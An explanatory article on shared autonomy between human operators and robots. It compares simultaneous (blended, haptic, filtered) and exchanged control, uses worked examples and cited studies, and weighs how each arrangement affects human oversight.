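# Simultaneous and Exchanged Control in Shared Autonomy Between Human Operators and Robots

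## What shared autonomy is and how control can be divided

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot both purposefully direct what the robot does while it runs. The term comes from robotics, and researchers apply it to surgical instruments, wheelchairs, cars, space manipulators and household machines. Control can be simultaneous, with the person and the robot acting at the same time, or exchanged, with the two taking turns. The choice affects how well the person can follow what the robot is doing, correct it and take responsibility for it.

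A robot arm that picks goods off a shelf and a robot vacuum that cleans a flat both have a robot controller, the software that turns goals and sensor readings into motor commands. Each may also have an operator, the person who directs or supervises the robot while it runs, from beside it or from a distant console. For distant operators, the handbook chapter *Telerobotics* (2016) distinguishes the operator's local site, which has the input and display devices, from the remote site, which has the robot and the objects it handles.

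In teleoperation, the operator controls the robot directly from a distance. For example, the operator moves a joystick, and the controller converts that movement into motion of the robot's arm. The goal comes entirely from the operator. In supervisory control, the operator sets a goal, such as fetching a particular box, and monitors the robot while the controller plans and carries out the motions. Full autonomy removes the operator, as when a robot vacuum starts on a timer in an empty flat and cleans the floor alone. These arrangements require very different amounts of a person's time. A teleoperated robot needs someone for the whole task, as the interview study *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* points out, whereas a delivery robot can take orders at intervals and work unwatched in between.

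### Two axes instead of one scale

Much of the research on human-robot interaction places these arrangements on a line, with the joystick at one end and the timer at the other, and measures a robot's autonomy by how little the person does. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, object that such a line is zero-sum, so that if human involvement is 90%, robot involvement has to be 10%. If h is the human's involvement and r is the robot's, the line requires h + r = 1.

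Two of their examples don't fit the equation. A drone swarm under human command keeps its operator busy, and the drones also do much goal-directed work themselves, so h and r are both high. A "wandering" robot that roams a building with no direction has no operator and no goal, so both are low. A single scale would place the swarm next to a teleoperated robot, because both keep an operator busy, and the wandering robot next to the vacuum.

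Kim and colleagues therefore let the two quantities vary independently. Their horizontal axis, operational autonomy, measures how uninvolved the human operator is at runtime, while the robot is operating. They call this "disinvolvement" so that a high value always means more autonomy. The vertical axis, intentional autonomy, is the degree of the robot's goal-directed involvement at runtime. To score on it, a robot must act towards a goal that it represents internally. Reaching a goal by accident does not count, and the definition does not require self-awareness. They argue that a robot can have its own goals in this sense even though people build and program it, just as a child grounded by its parents has lost independence but still sets goals within the limits. The taxonomy treats what programmers fixed beforehand separately, and a robot with a heavily scripted task can still behave in a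 goal-directed way once it is running.

Shared autonomy is the degree to which operator and robot are both intentionally involved at runtime. If either contributes nothing, there is no shared autonomy, which rules out pure teleoperation and a robot vacuum running on a timer. Shared autonomy is high when the two are more equally involved and low when one does nearly everything. This comparison partly returns to the older thinking in proportions, since two parties can be equally involved by both doing a lot or both doing a little. Kim and colleagues give no formula for either axis, but the scheme sorts cases well enough without one.

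Shneiderman (2020) had proposed a similar separation for artificial intelligence in general, with automation on one axis and human control on the other, to argue that designers should aim for high levels of both. Kim and colleagues do not recommend any particular corner of their diagram.

The taxonomy is based partly on a systematic review of papers from four leading venues in the field. The review included every full research article up to the end of July 2023 whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "auton", 500 papers in all. Of these, 235 defined autonomy, 98 explicitly and 137 implicitly. Another 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle", and the remaining 27 either mentioned robot autonomy only when summarising earlier work or referred to human autonomy. Among the 235 papers with a definition, 178 understood autonomy as operational, 49 as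 shared and 3 as intentional. A paper could count under more than one form.

The counts are less certain than they appear, because four researchers reached consensus on only 40 papers, and a single annotator handled each of the other 460 unless the case was ambiguous. Only 3 papers support the vertical axis, so it is largely Kim and colleagues' own proposal, and few in the field already described autonomy that way. I would expect this in a literature that mostly measured the operator's absence, and it is not evidence against the axis. But it means that most older evidence about "autonomy" describes how much the human did, and readers must infer the robot's part from the details.

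### Acting together and taking turns

Kim and colleagues distinguish simultaneous from exchanged control only by timing. In simultaneous control, the operator and the robot act at the same time. In their example of the arm at the shelf, the robot performs the picking movements while the operator sets the direction and speed of the task. The resulting motion depends on both at every instant, so the controller needs a rule for combining their contributions.

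In exchanged control, only one party acts at a time. For example, a person might carry a robot vacuum from room to room and let it clean each room without help. A handover, or transfer of control from one party to the other, occurs each time the person sets the vacuum down or picks it up. The same vacuum running on a timer would be fully autonomous, so the classification depends on how a robot is used rather than on the robot itself.

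Kim and colleagues made up both examples to explain the terms. They show that the amount of human work does not determine whether control is simultaneous or exchanged. Someone who carries a vacuum around for ten minutes may contribute as much as someone who sets the pace of an arm for the same time. The distinction depends on whether the robot is also acting during those ten minutes, and some real systems are hard to classify this way.

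The distinction is much older than these names. It goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology technical report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes the report's definitions, under which human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) quotes another wording, in which sharing requires only that both be active at once. This wording omits the condition that the task be the same, and some of the hard cases depend on that condition.

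The same 1978 report is also a main source of the one-dimensional picture. It lists ten levels, from human control to computer autonomy, and Shneiderman identifies this list as a central expression of the belief in computer autonomy that he wants to replace.

Much of the rest of the vocabulary came from space robotics, because distance made direct control hard and the robots of the time could not work reliably alone. Ferrell and Sheridan introduced supervisory control for remote robots in 1967. The human would set intermediate goals, and the robot would reach them by itself. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the phrase "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Engineers there designed systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and adjusted the action to fit it. Writers of the period treated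 both shared and traded control as forms of supervisory control. The term "shared autonomy" appeared nearly twenty years later, with projects such as ROTEX, a German space-robot experiment of the early 1990s in which the robot used its own sensors for low-level work such as turning a shaft.

### Why "shared control" is an unreliable label

Strictly, shared control means simultaneous control, but writers apply the term to almost any mix of human and machine control. De Winter and colleagues complain that even human-factors experts do this, and that many of the systems described this way use traded control, in which the automation carries out the task while the person monitors.

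Researchers have long defined shared control differently. Abbink and colleagues collected definitions from different fields and found no common one. Sheridan once defined it as the human supervising some variables and directly controlling others. In Endsley and Kaber's definition, the human and computer both generate options, the human selects one, and both carry it out. A group working on brain-machine interfaces wanted the control signal always to reflect both brain and sensor input, specifically to exclude traded control.

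Abbink and colleagues then offered a strict definition of shared control. Human and robot must interact "congruently in a perception-action cycle", the continuous loop of sensing, acting and sensing the effect, and the task must be one that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. This definition excludes traded control, because the human leaves the loop for a while and has to find a way back in. It also excludes warning lights, because they inform the operator but don't move anything.

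Usage still varies despite the strict definition. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) lists switching between the operator and the robot as one of three kinds of shared control. This classification has a mathematical basis, because many systems use an arbitration function to set how much each party's input counts. If the robot's weight can take any value from 0 to 1, switching is the special case in which the weight jumps between 0 and 1. Switching and simultaneous control can therefore look to an engineer like two settings of one formula, although they may feel like different jobs to the operator.

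*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) treats "shared autonomy" and "shared control" as synonyms that cover both blending and switching. Hagenow and colleagues also use the terms interchangeably, but mention an earlier survey that separated them by who adjusts the robot's level of autonomy, the human (shared control) or the system (shared autonomy). *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) uses "shared control" in the strict sense and compares it with "control switching" on a telepresence robot. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses "shared autonomy" broadly for any distribution of control authority between operator and system, and includes how to allocate that authority over time as part of the problem.

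A reader who finds a benefit reported for "shared control" therefore has to check whether the human and robot acted at the same time before crediting it to simultaneous control. Many publications use the phrase. Abbink and colleagues counted 348 in one engineering database for 1966 to 1999, and 2,078 for 2000 to 2016. The terms "simultaneous" and "exchanged" have the advantage of specifying the timing.

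### What human oversight requires

Human oversight is an operator's ability to know what the robot is doing, to change it in time and to answer for the result. An operator can have some of these abilities without the others, and the robot's "level of autonomy" is a poor measure of any of them.

To know what the robot is doing, an operator needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in the scene, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator who sees the arm slow down near a glass jar, but cannot tell whether it has detected the jar or merely reached the end of a programmed movement, has perceived the change without understanding it or being able to anticipate what follows. To change the robot's behaviour in time, the operator must be able to act quickly as well as have permission to intervene. A stop button is of little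 use if the jar falls before anyone can press it. Abbink and colleagues recommend that when human and robot are in conflict, the robot should leave the human both the time and the ability to influence its actions.

A person answers for the result if they can fairly be asked to explain what happened and accept responsibility for it. Suppose a robot vacuum drags a spilled drink across a carpet while its owner is in another room. The owner chose to put the vacuum there and had the authority to lift it off the floor at any moment, but didn't know there was a reason to. How much blame they deserve is open to argument.

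Work on medical robots makes similar distinctions. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that descriptions of a clinical system state separately who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable, because a single autonomy label hides these differences. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) observes that automation turns people from direct operators into supervisors, and argues that people must keep authority even over systems that work without intervention. Authority alone is not enough, however, as the example of the vacuum's owner shows.

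Papers on shared autonomy provide limited evidence about such failures. Kim and colleagues report that most papers defining shared autonomy, or a closely related concept, emphasise its benefits, particularly the flexibility of letting either the human or the robot decide when to take or yield control. Many of the tests are also small. Of the 195 recent papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, usually because they included no user study or only an informal demonstration. Among studies with more than two participants, the median was 10.

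The drawbacks are better documented in human-factors research, which studies how people perceive, decide and make mistakes when they work with machines. The field has decades of material from aviation on pilots who trusted automation too much, lost practice or lost track of the situation. Most of that material concerns traded control, so it cannot show by itself that simultaneous control works better. Abbink and colleagues hoped that simultaneous control would work better, but conceded in 2018 that solid evidence was lacking. They blamed a "rather self-confirming approach" to evaluation that they had often followed themselves.

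## Simultaneous control: how two inputs become one motion

In simultaneous control, the rule for combining the operator's and the robot's inputs determines what the operator can stop, redirect or overrule. The shelf-picking arm that Kim and colleagues imagine is a simple first example.

### The arm at the shelf

Kim and colleagues do not specify how their arm works inside. One way to build it is to let the controller plan a path from the arm's resting position to the item. Write the path as x(s), where s is the distance covered along it in metres and x(s) is the position of the gripper at that distance. The operator's joystick sets ds/dt, the rate at which s changes. The velocity of the gripper is then

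dx/dt = x′(s) · ds/dt.

The robot supplies x′(s), the direction of the path at the current point, and the operator supplies ds/dt. Pushing the stick forward makes s grow and moves the gripper towards the shelf. Pulling it back makes s shrink, and the gripper retraces its path. Because the two terms multiply, the arm stops when the operator lets go of the stick, whatever the controller has planned. The operator has complete control over timing but can't change the shape of the path. If the path runs too close to a glass jar, the operator can stop short of the jar or back away from it, but cannot steer around it.

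*Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken, 2023) describes a system that Jain and colleagues built in 2015 for people with motor impairments. An autonomous planner divides the task into segments, and the user controls how fast the arm moves along each one and when it goes on to the next. These two inputs are enough for a complex task. Under fully manual control, the user has to keep switching which movements the joystick controls, because an assistive arm can often move in six or more independent ways and a joystick in only two. In research the paper cites, this switching took up about 18% of task time, and three people who used such an arm every day said they had given up using it for basic tasks like eating and relied on caregivers instead.

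Other designs let the operator control more than timing. One template for pouring water keeps the mouth of the bottle above the cup while the user controls the tilt. *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti et al., 2021) describes inspection robots whose operators bend the planned path by changing its parameters, while an algorithm adjusts the same parameters to avoid collisions and keep the path smooth. Their adjustments may conflict. Designers can avoid this by giving the operator and the algorithm separate joints or axes to control. Otherwise they need an arbitration rule, the most familiar being a weighted average.

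### Blending two commands

In blending, the controller adds the operator's command to the robot's after giving each a weight:

u = (1 − a) · u_human + a · u_robot.

Here u is the command sent to the motors, and a is a weight from 0 (full operator control) to 1 (full robot control). Papers differ on whose input the weight applies to. Selvaggio and colleagues, for example, write the same formula with the weight on the human.

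Suppose the operator pushes the gripper straight ahead at (0.10, 0.00) metres per second, where the second number is sideways speed. The robot's plan is to move at (0.06, 0.08), towards an item further to the side. With a = 0.25, the forward speed is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.09, and the sideways speed is 0.75 × 0.00 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02. The gripper therefore moves at (0.09, 0.02), about 13 degrees off the operator's line, compared with 53 degrees if the robot alone were in control.

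Letting go of the stick has a different effect here than on the fixed path. If the operator's command drops to zero and a stays at 0.25, the gripper continues at a quarter of the robot's speed. A designer who wants the gripper to stop when the operator lets go has to add a separate rule.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, proposed this formula as a common description of methods that engineers had treated as unrelated. Some older systems surround obstacles with an imaginary repulsive force, which amounts to blending the operator's command with an avoidance command at a constant weight. Others hold the operator near a fixed route, and the weight corresponds to how firmly they hold. Dragan and Srinivasa argued that the weight should instead depend on how sure the robot is of what the operator wants. One of their measures of confidence is

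c = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 cm and the gripper is 30 cm from the predicted item, c is 0.25. At 10 cm it is 0.75. A controller that simply sets a = c will therefore take over gradually as the gripper approaches the item.

Two opposed commands can cancel out, so an arm that blends the operator's command with the robot's can stall while the operator is still pushing. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the operator can always get out of such a stall by giving some other command, unless the robot's command directly opposes every possible input with exactly the weight needed to cancel it, or the robot has full control and commands no motion. The proof does not guarantee that the operator will find such a command quickly.

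### Inferring the goal from the operator's motion

A robot that helps someone reach for an item must first work out which item they want. The crudest method picks whichever item is currently nearest to the gripper. Dragan and Srinivasa call this "amnesic" prediction because it ignores how the gripper got there.

Their alternative uses the whole movement. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the movement so far is proportional to the probability of that movement given the goal, multiplied by the goal's initial probability. To estimate the probability of a movement, they assume that people move roughly efficiently, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. After some simplification, the score for each goal depends on how much longer the route to it through the gripper's current position is than the best direct route from the start.

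Suppose the gripper has travelled 30 cm. The jar was 50 cm from the start and is now 30 cm away, so the full route to it is 60 cm, a detour of 10 cm. The box was 70 cm from the start and is now 41 cm away, so the full route to it is 71 cm, a detour of only 1 cm. If both items were equally likely at first and every 10 cm of detour divides the likelihood by e (about 2.7), the box now has a probability of about 71%, whereas the nearest-item method would have chosen the jar.

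Dragan and Srinivasa tested both methods on recordings of people controlling a robot arm. The method with memory identified the right object for significantly more of the movement. The target was always the farther of two objects, which favoured this method, but it still did better when they allowed for that. It typically erred when two objects lay in line, because a slight wobble in the movement pushed the prediction towards the farther one. Some people moved one joint at a time, which also caused errors because the method assumes short paths.

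Inference from accumulated evidence has another drawback, which appears when the operator changes their mind. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) found that the confidence of a widely used version of the Bayesian method can grow without limit. Each moment of motion towards a goal adds to the logarithm of that goal's probability, and only motion towards something else subtracts from it. If each tenth of a second of movement towards the jar doubles the odds in its favour, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 after one second, and the operator has to push towards the box for another full second to bring them back to even. After ten seconds of reaching for the jar, the correction also takes ten seconds.

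Aronson and Short propose giving old evidence less weight by multiplying the accumulated total by a number k below 1 at every step. With k = 0.8 in the same example, the odds never exceed 32 to 1, and 0.4 seconds of contrary movement reverses them. Aronson and Short did not test this change on users. It would affect how quickly an operator can redirect the robot, but a designer could easily overlook it because the original method assumes that users never change their goals.

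### How much help operators wanted

Dragan and Srinivasa tested how readily a robot should act on its guess about the user's goal. Eight students, four men and four women, controlled a robot arm with camera-tracked body movements to grasp one of two objects on a table. In the timid mode, the weight given to the robot's input rose with its confidence but levelled off before the robot took full charge. In the aggressive mode, the robot took charge as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Each student tried both modes on easy and hard tasks. The robot's prediction was right in half the tasks and initially wrong in the other half. The experimenters produced the right predictions by telling the robot the goal, and the wrong ones by using the nearest-item method with the target placed farther away.

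A task took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and tasks with a wrong prediction took 30.1 seconds longer than those with a right one. The aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower than the timid mode overall, but this difference depends on the robot being wrong half the time. On hard tasks with a right prediction, every student was faster with the aggressive mode. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that aggressive help would save time overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. If they weighted right and wrong cases by how often each occurs, this threshold implies that aggressive help saved about 9 seconds when the robot was right and added about 48 when it was wrong.

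Students' preferences broadly followed task times, with a correlation of 0.66, but there were exceptions. On easy tasks, when the robot's prediction was right, some students chose the timid mode although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others were satisfied with the aggressive mode, and the task went smoothly, but they did not realise that the robot was in control. They were following its motion and thought the arm was matching their movements very well.

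Eight students are too few to establish the 16% figure as a general rule, and the value would change with the robot, the task and the seriousness of a mistake. The comparison is also not purely about blending, since *Natural Gradient Shared Control* classifies the aggressive mode as a form of control switching. The experiment most strongly supports the finding that confident wrong help can do much more harm than confident right help does good. In the journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user.

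### Two forces on one handle

In the systems above, the operator moves an input device and software calculates the weights. Haptic shared control combines the inputs physically. The operator and the robot both apply force to the same handle, wheel or arm, which moves according to the total force, and each can sense the other's push.

Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, set out the mechanics for a steering wheel with a motor attached. The driver, the motor and the road each exert a torque, or turning force. The motor behaves like a spring with a damper. Its torque, ignoring the gearing between motor and wheel, is

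τ_A = K_A(θ_A − θ) + B_A(dθ_A/dt − dθ/dt),

where θ is the actual angle of the wheel and θ_A is the angle that the automation aims for. The stiffness K_A determines how hard the motor pulls for each degree of difference, and the damping B_A determines how strongly it reacts to differences in speed. The driver's arm follows a similar equation, with its own stiffness K_H, its own target angle θ_H and a term for the inertia of the arm.

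Now let the wheel come to rest and leave out the road. The two spring forces must balance, which gives

θ = (K_H · θ_H + K_A · θ_A) / (K_H + K_A).

This is the blending formula again, with a = K_A / (K_H + K_A). Suppose the driver wants the wheel 10 degrees to the left, the motor is set for 10 degrees to the right, and the driver's arm is three times as stiff as the motor. The wheel settles 5 degrees to the left. If the driver tenses up until the arm is nine times as stiff as the motor, the wheel moves to 8 degrees left.

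With a joystick, the weight is a number in the software. On a shared wheel, the driver can change it at once by gripping harder, and can feel from the motor's pull when the automation is steering differently. This advantage depends on the motor being weak enough for the driver to push back, so Izadi and Ghasemi keep its stiffness modest, close to that of a human arm. A much stiffer motor would raise a to nearly 1, and the driver would feel the disagreement but could do little about it.

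One proposal is to vary the motor's stiffness and damping during the drive. The controller predicts the car's motion a short way ahead and chooses values that keep three quantities small: the gap between the wheel and the driver's target, the gap between the wheel and the automation's target, and the torque between driver and motor. In simulations of a car avoiding an obstacle, the motor softened when the purpose was to yield to the driver and stiffened when the driver's steering was insufficient. No human drivers took part, so the simulations show that the mechanics work but not how people respond. Experiments with real drivers have studied whether they stay aware. A motor that stiffens in an emergency also makes it harder for the driver to overrule the automation when an error by the automation would be most dangerous.

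A robot can also use force to guide an operator without having its own plan for the whole task. A "virtual fixture" is a software-defined boundary or track that the operator feels as resistance, somewhat like a ruler guiding a pencil. In one system that Hagenow and colleagues describe, virtual fixtures help a surgeon pass a needle accurately while suturing. In another, the fixtures adjust when the guidance is wrong or the desired path changes.

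### Why an average can be worse than either choice

Blending and haptic shared control both produce a compromise, which can be bad even when both original plans are good. Suppose a post stands 40 cm in front of the gripper, and the gripper must pass at least 10 cm to one side of the post's centre. The operator commands (0.08, −0.06) metres per second, which is forward and left, while the robot commands (0.08, 0.06), which is forward and right. Either command alone would clear the post by a wide margin. With a = 0.5, the average is (0.08, 0.00), and the gripper drives straight into the post.

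Unequal weights can also cause a collision. The gripper reaches the post after 5 seconds, having moved sideways by 0.30 × |2a − 1| metres. It must move at least 0.10 metres to clear the post, so every weight between one third and two thirds causes a collision if both commands stay the same. A weight that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 as the robot becomes more confident must cross this range. A shared steering wheel has the same problem, because it stays straight when the human and the robot pull in opposite directions with equal stiffness.

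Averaging can fail because the safe commands form two separate groups, one to the left of the post and one to the right, and the average of a command from each group can fall in the gap between them. Averaging is safe when every mixture of acceptable commands is also acceptable. This condition holds in open space, but obstacles break it. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* argues more generally that a blended action may be worse than following either party alone.

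In practice the commands rarely stay constant for 5 seconds. Dragan and Srinivasa observed that when the robot headed for the wrong object, users quickly moved against it, which lowered its confidence and gave them back control. But the operator has to notice the problem and correct it before the gripper arrives.

Better weights solve only part of the problem. In *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, Bowman and Zhang set a separate weight for each of the six ways a gripper can move and turn. They argue that a single weight gives the robot too much influence in some of them and too little in others. Separate weights are useful when the operator is good at positioning the gripper and bad at rotating it. They do not help with the post, where the entire disagreement is about sideways motion. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement*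 (2021) replaces the hand-written weighting rule with a learned one. The learned rule outperformed direct control in reach-and-grasp experiments, though these used simulated controllers in place of human operators.

### Executing the nearest permitted command

Another approach preserves the operator's command as far as possible. The controller works out which commands are permitted, usually those that avoid collisions or respect some limit, and executes the one closest to the operator's. In symbols, it chooses the u in the permitted set that minimises ‖u − u_human‖², where u_human is the operator's command.

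At the post, the operator's command of (0.08, −0.06) is already permitted, so the gripper goes left as directed. The robot's preference for the right has no effect, because the controller uses information about the post only to rule out commands. If the operator steers straight at the post with (0.10, 0.00), the nearest permitted commands are about (0.094, 0.024) and its mirror image on the left. The two are equally close, so the controller needs a tie-breaking rule, and near the tie a tiny movement of the stick can switch the arm from one side to the other.

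In the strictest version, which engineers call minimal intervention, the operator's command goes through unchanged unless it would lead to an unsafe state. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* describes work of this kind by Broad and colleagues and develops a more gradual alternative. Its controller computes the command that best serves the operator's aims while limiting how far the resulting behaviour departs from what the robot would do alone. To do this, it multiplies the operator's command by a matrix that reflects how sharply the robot's autonomous action changes with position. In open space that action changes little, so the operator's command passes almost unaltered. Near an obstacle or a goal it changes quickly, and the matrix stretches the command in one direction and shrinks it in others. In what the method's developers call a preliminary study, sixteen people used a joystick to pick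 and place objects with a simulated arm. They completed the task more efficiently with this method than with several alternatives, and they kept more authority.

Some engineers want a proof that the combined motion is safe. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) starts from requirements written in a formal language, such as a rule that a wheelchair must never hit an obstacle on the way to its destination. An earlier method met such requirements by switching control between the human and the robot, but its commands could differ greatly from what the human wanted. The 2019 method looks for robot behaviour that provably meets the requirements while staying as close as possible to the human's commands. The proof applies only to the mathematical model of the wheelchair and its surroundings, so it does not cover a step in the floor that the model leaves out.

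The same dependence limits every filter. If the camera misses the post, the controller will allow a command that hits it. A filter also does little for someone who cannot produce a usable command. Hagenow and colleagues point out that people who control a robot through muscle or brain signals often could not complete the task from their raw input. These users need a robot that adds motion towards the goal, so blending or goal-directed optimisation is more useful to them than a filter that only blocks commands.

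### Faster tasks, mixed opinions

Optimisation can also help the operator reach a goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) argued that a robot that first predicts one goal and then blends towards it may offer little help until the prediction is fairly certain. The paper's controller keeps a probability for every possible goal and chooses the action with the lowest expected remaining cost across all of them. If the jar and the box stand side by side on a distant shelf, the robot can start moving before it is clear which one the operator wants, because both require moving towards the shelf. The exact calculation is too large to carry out, because it would have to account for everything the robot might later learn about the operator's goal. Hindsight optimisation approximates it by evaluating each action as if the goal were about to become known.

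In a user study, people finished tasks faster and with less input than with the usual predict-then-blend method. But their ratings were mixed, and they described a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly. Javdani and colleagues extended the work in a 2018 journal article. Aronson and Short cite that article and write that users remained unsatisfied with the system even though its measured performance improved. They add that users in other research particularly disliked assistance that did not mix in their raw commands.

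Aronson and Short offer an explanation that does not assume people are irrational about control. They analysed the method in a simplified setting with no obstacles, where the robot's estimate of an action's value depends only on how directly the action points towards each goal. In this setting, the robot always moves towards the average position of the goals, weighted by their current probabilities. With two equally likely goals, that is the midpoint between them. The operator's joystick controls the arm only indirectly, by changing the probabilities and so moving an invisible target that the arm follows. Aronson and Short compare this to driving a car whose speed can be changed only through the cruise control.

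The method also restricts where the arm can go. In the same simplified setting, the operator can move it anywhere within the region enclosed by the goals but not out of it, and from outside the region the arm heads inward whatever the operator does. More generally, the operator can only get the robot to take actions that are best for some weighting of its listed goals. Someone who wants to push the jar aside to inspect what is behind it cannot convey this if "behind the jar" is not on the list. This limitation is more serious for human oversight than a low satisfaction score, because a system can be fast and comfortable to use yet leave the operator unable to make the correction that an unforeseen situation requires.

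Measured performance and opinion can also diverge simply because assistance reduces the number of inputs but makes each one take more thought. Kronhardt and colleagues describe a system that changes which arm movements the joystick controls to suit the situation. In an early two-dimensional test with 23 participants, people completed the task faster but found the controls more complex. In a later test with a realistic virtual arm, participants switched modes less often, but neither their speed nor their perceived workload improved. They complained that they could not predict what the stick would do.

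### What learned and generative models have changed

Hagenow and colleagues' 2026 review gives the best picture of which methods researchers use. They searched three leading general robotics venues for papers published from 2020 to 2024, and 195 of the 405 they found presented work on shared control or shared autonomy. Of these, 41 used optimisation, 32 used input blending and 12 used traded, or exchanged, control, though a paper could count under several methods. Combining inputs therefore received more attention in these papers than taking turns. Haptic devices supplied the operator's input in 44 papers, and in 111 the main benefit to the human was that the quality of their input improved. The review left out specialist venues and conferences on human-robot interaction, so its figures describe research in general robotics, not what people use in factories or hospitals.

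The evidence from users has not grown at the same rate. Hagenow and colleagues found a median of 10 participants, little more than the eight students of 2012. Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, which is too short to show whether people learn to anticipate an assistant, come to depend on it or begin to choose tasks that suit it. The review also found no common set of tasks and measures, so results for different blending methods are hard to compare.

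*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* still used the basic formula in 2025, describing arbitration with a weight between 0 and 1. The biggest change is in how the robot's input is produced. Engineers once had to specify the possible goals and the path to each. They can now train a generative model on human demonstrations, and it produces plausible movements for situations that no one programmed individually.

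Early systems used such models to simplify the controls. A model learned a small set of coordinated movements from demonstrations, so that moving a joystick along one axis might make the gripper reach, turn and tilt at once. Later versions change which movements the joystick controls as the operator's goal becomes clearer, or use a language model to select the mapping from joystick to robot movement.

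More recent methods work on the action itself, using a diffusion model that learns to turn random noise, step by step, into actions that resemble its training examples. One of the first methods to apply this to shared autonomy treats the operator's command as a noisy version of a good action and uses the model to remove the noise. The method first adds more noise to the command, and the amount sets the balance between operator and model, since more noise leaves less of the original command. A diffusion model can also represent several distinct good actions without averaging them. At the post, it can produce a movement to the left or to the right, where a weighted sum might produce one through the middle. This avoids the averaging failure, provided that the demonstrations included both routes and the model has learned them well.

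The operator must still be able to choose between the routes. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering*, one of the methods Hagenow and colleagues review, a person gives the robot a hint by marking a point, sketching a path or nudging the arm. The hint makes some of the model's movements more likely without changing the model, unlike in systems that use corrections for training. The operator can thus influence the shape of the movement as well as its timing, whereas the shelf-picking arm's path was fixed. But the method has to balance the hint against the movements the model has learned, so an unusual hint may pull the robot towards behaviour it performs badly, or have less effect than the operator intended.

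A system with a learned component can still have the operator and robot take turns instead of controlling the motion simultaneously. *Affective Shared Autonomy* uses a learned model to estimate the operator's emotional state from facial video, heart signals and arm movements, and offers help when signs of frustration or fatigue persist. When the robot helps with one of its two pairs of arms, it suspends the operator's commands to that pair. The operator continues to control the other pair.

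Hagenow and colleagues regard the generative work as immature. Generative robot policies remain brittle outside their training conditions, and diffusion models can respond slowly, which matters when an operator is steering at the same time. Researchers have begun to estimate when a model is uncertain, so that the robot can defer to the operator or ask for help, but Hagenow and colleagues do not consider these estimates reliable enough yet. Older blending methods share this weakness because their weight rises with estimated confidence, though an engineer can at least read that confidence from a formula. Researchers still have to learn how to measure the confidence of a large learned model.

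## Exchanged control: how one party hands over to the other

In exchanged control, the controller sends either the operator's command or the robot's command to the motors and ignores the other:

u = g · u_human + (1 − g) · u_robot, where g is either 0 or 1.

The operator has control when g is 1, and the robot has control when g is 0. This is the blending formula with the weight restricted to 0 or 1 (g = 1 − a). The designer must decide when g changes and who may change it, rather than how much each input counts.

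### When control changes and who may change it

Switching prevents the averaging failure at any single moment, but a badly timed handover can still drive the gripper into the post. Suppose the post is 5 seconds ahead, the operator steers left at 6 cm per second, and the robot steers right at the same speed once it has control. If control passes after 2.5 seconds, the gripper moves 15 cm left and then 15 cm back, so it hits the post.

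Any handover between about 1.7 and 3.3 seconds leaves the gripper too close to the post. Those times are one third and two thirds of the journey, the same fractions as the unsafe blending weights, because following each command for half the time leads to the same place as averaging them throughout. When the robot takes over, it can avoid the collision by planning a new path from wherever the operator left the gripper.

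Control can pass from the operator to the robot or from the robot to the operator, and either party can start each transfer, so a designer has four permissions to grant or withhold. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum can take control and give it back, while a vacuum that stops and beeps when it is stuck can give up control but cannot take it from the owner. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, call a system "human-initiative" if only the operator may switch control and "mixed-initiative" if both the operator and the software may. An operator has less authority when the software can take control back, even if the operator does the same amount of driving.

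### What triggers a handover

The operator's own choice is the simplest trigger. In the system that Chiou and colleagues built, the operator presses a button on a joypad to switch between driving a mobile robot and letting it navigate to a point on a map. In earlier work, they found that operators switched because they preferred one mode, saw the robot's performance drop, or expected it to drop. For example, someone who saw noise in the sensor readings might start driving before the robot got into difficulty. This trigger depends on the operator paying attention, and someone busy with another job may not notice that the robot has stopped.

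A robot can also request help. In a passage that Kim and colleagues quote, the roboticist Manuela Veloso defines symbiotic autonomy as an arrangement in which robots "explicitly include actions to ask for help from humans in their behavior policies". A behaviour policy is the rule that selects the robot's next action, so the robot can choose to ask for help just as it can choose to turn left or move forward. For example, a delivery robot without arms can plan a route that includes a lift, ask someone nearby to press the button, and carry on afterwards. The robot keeps control of the route and hands over only the button press.

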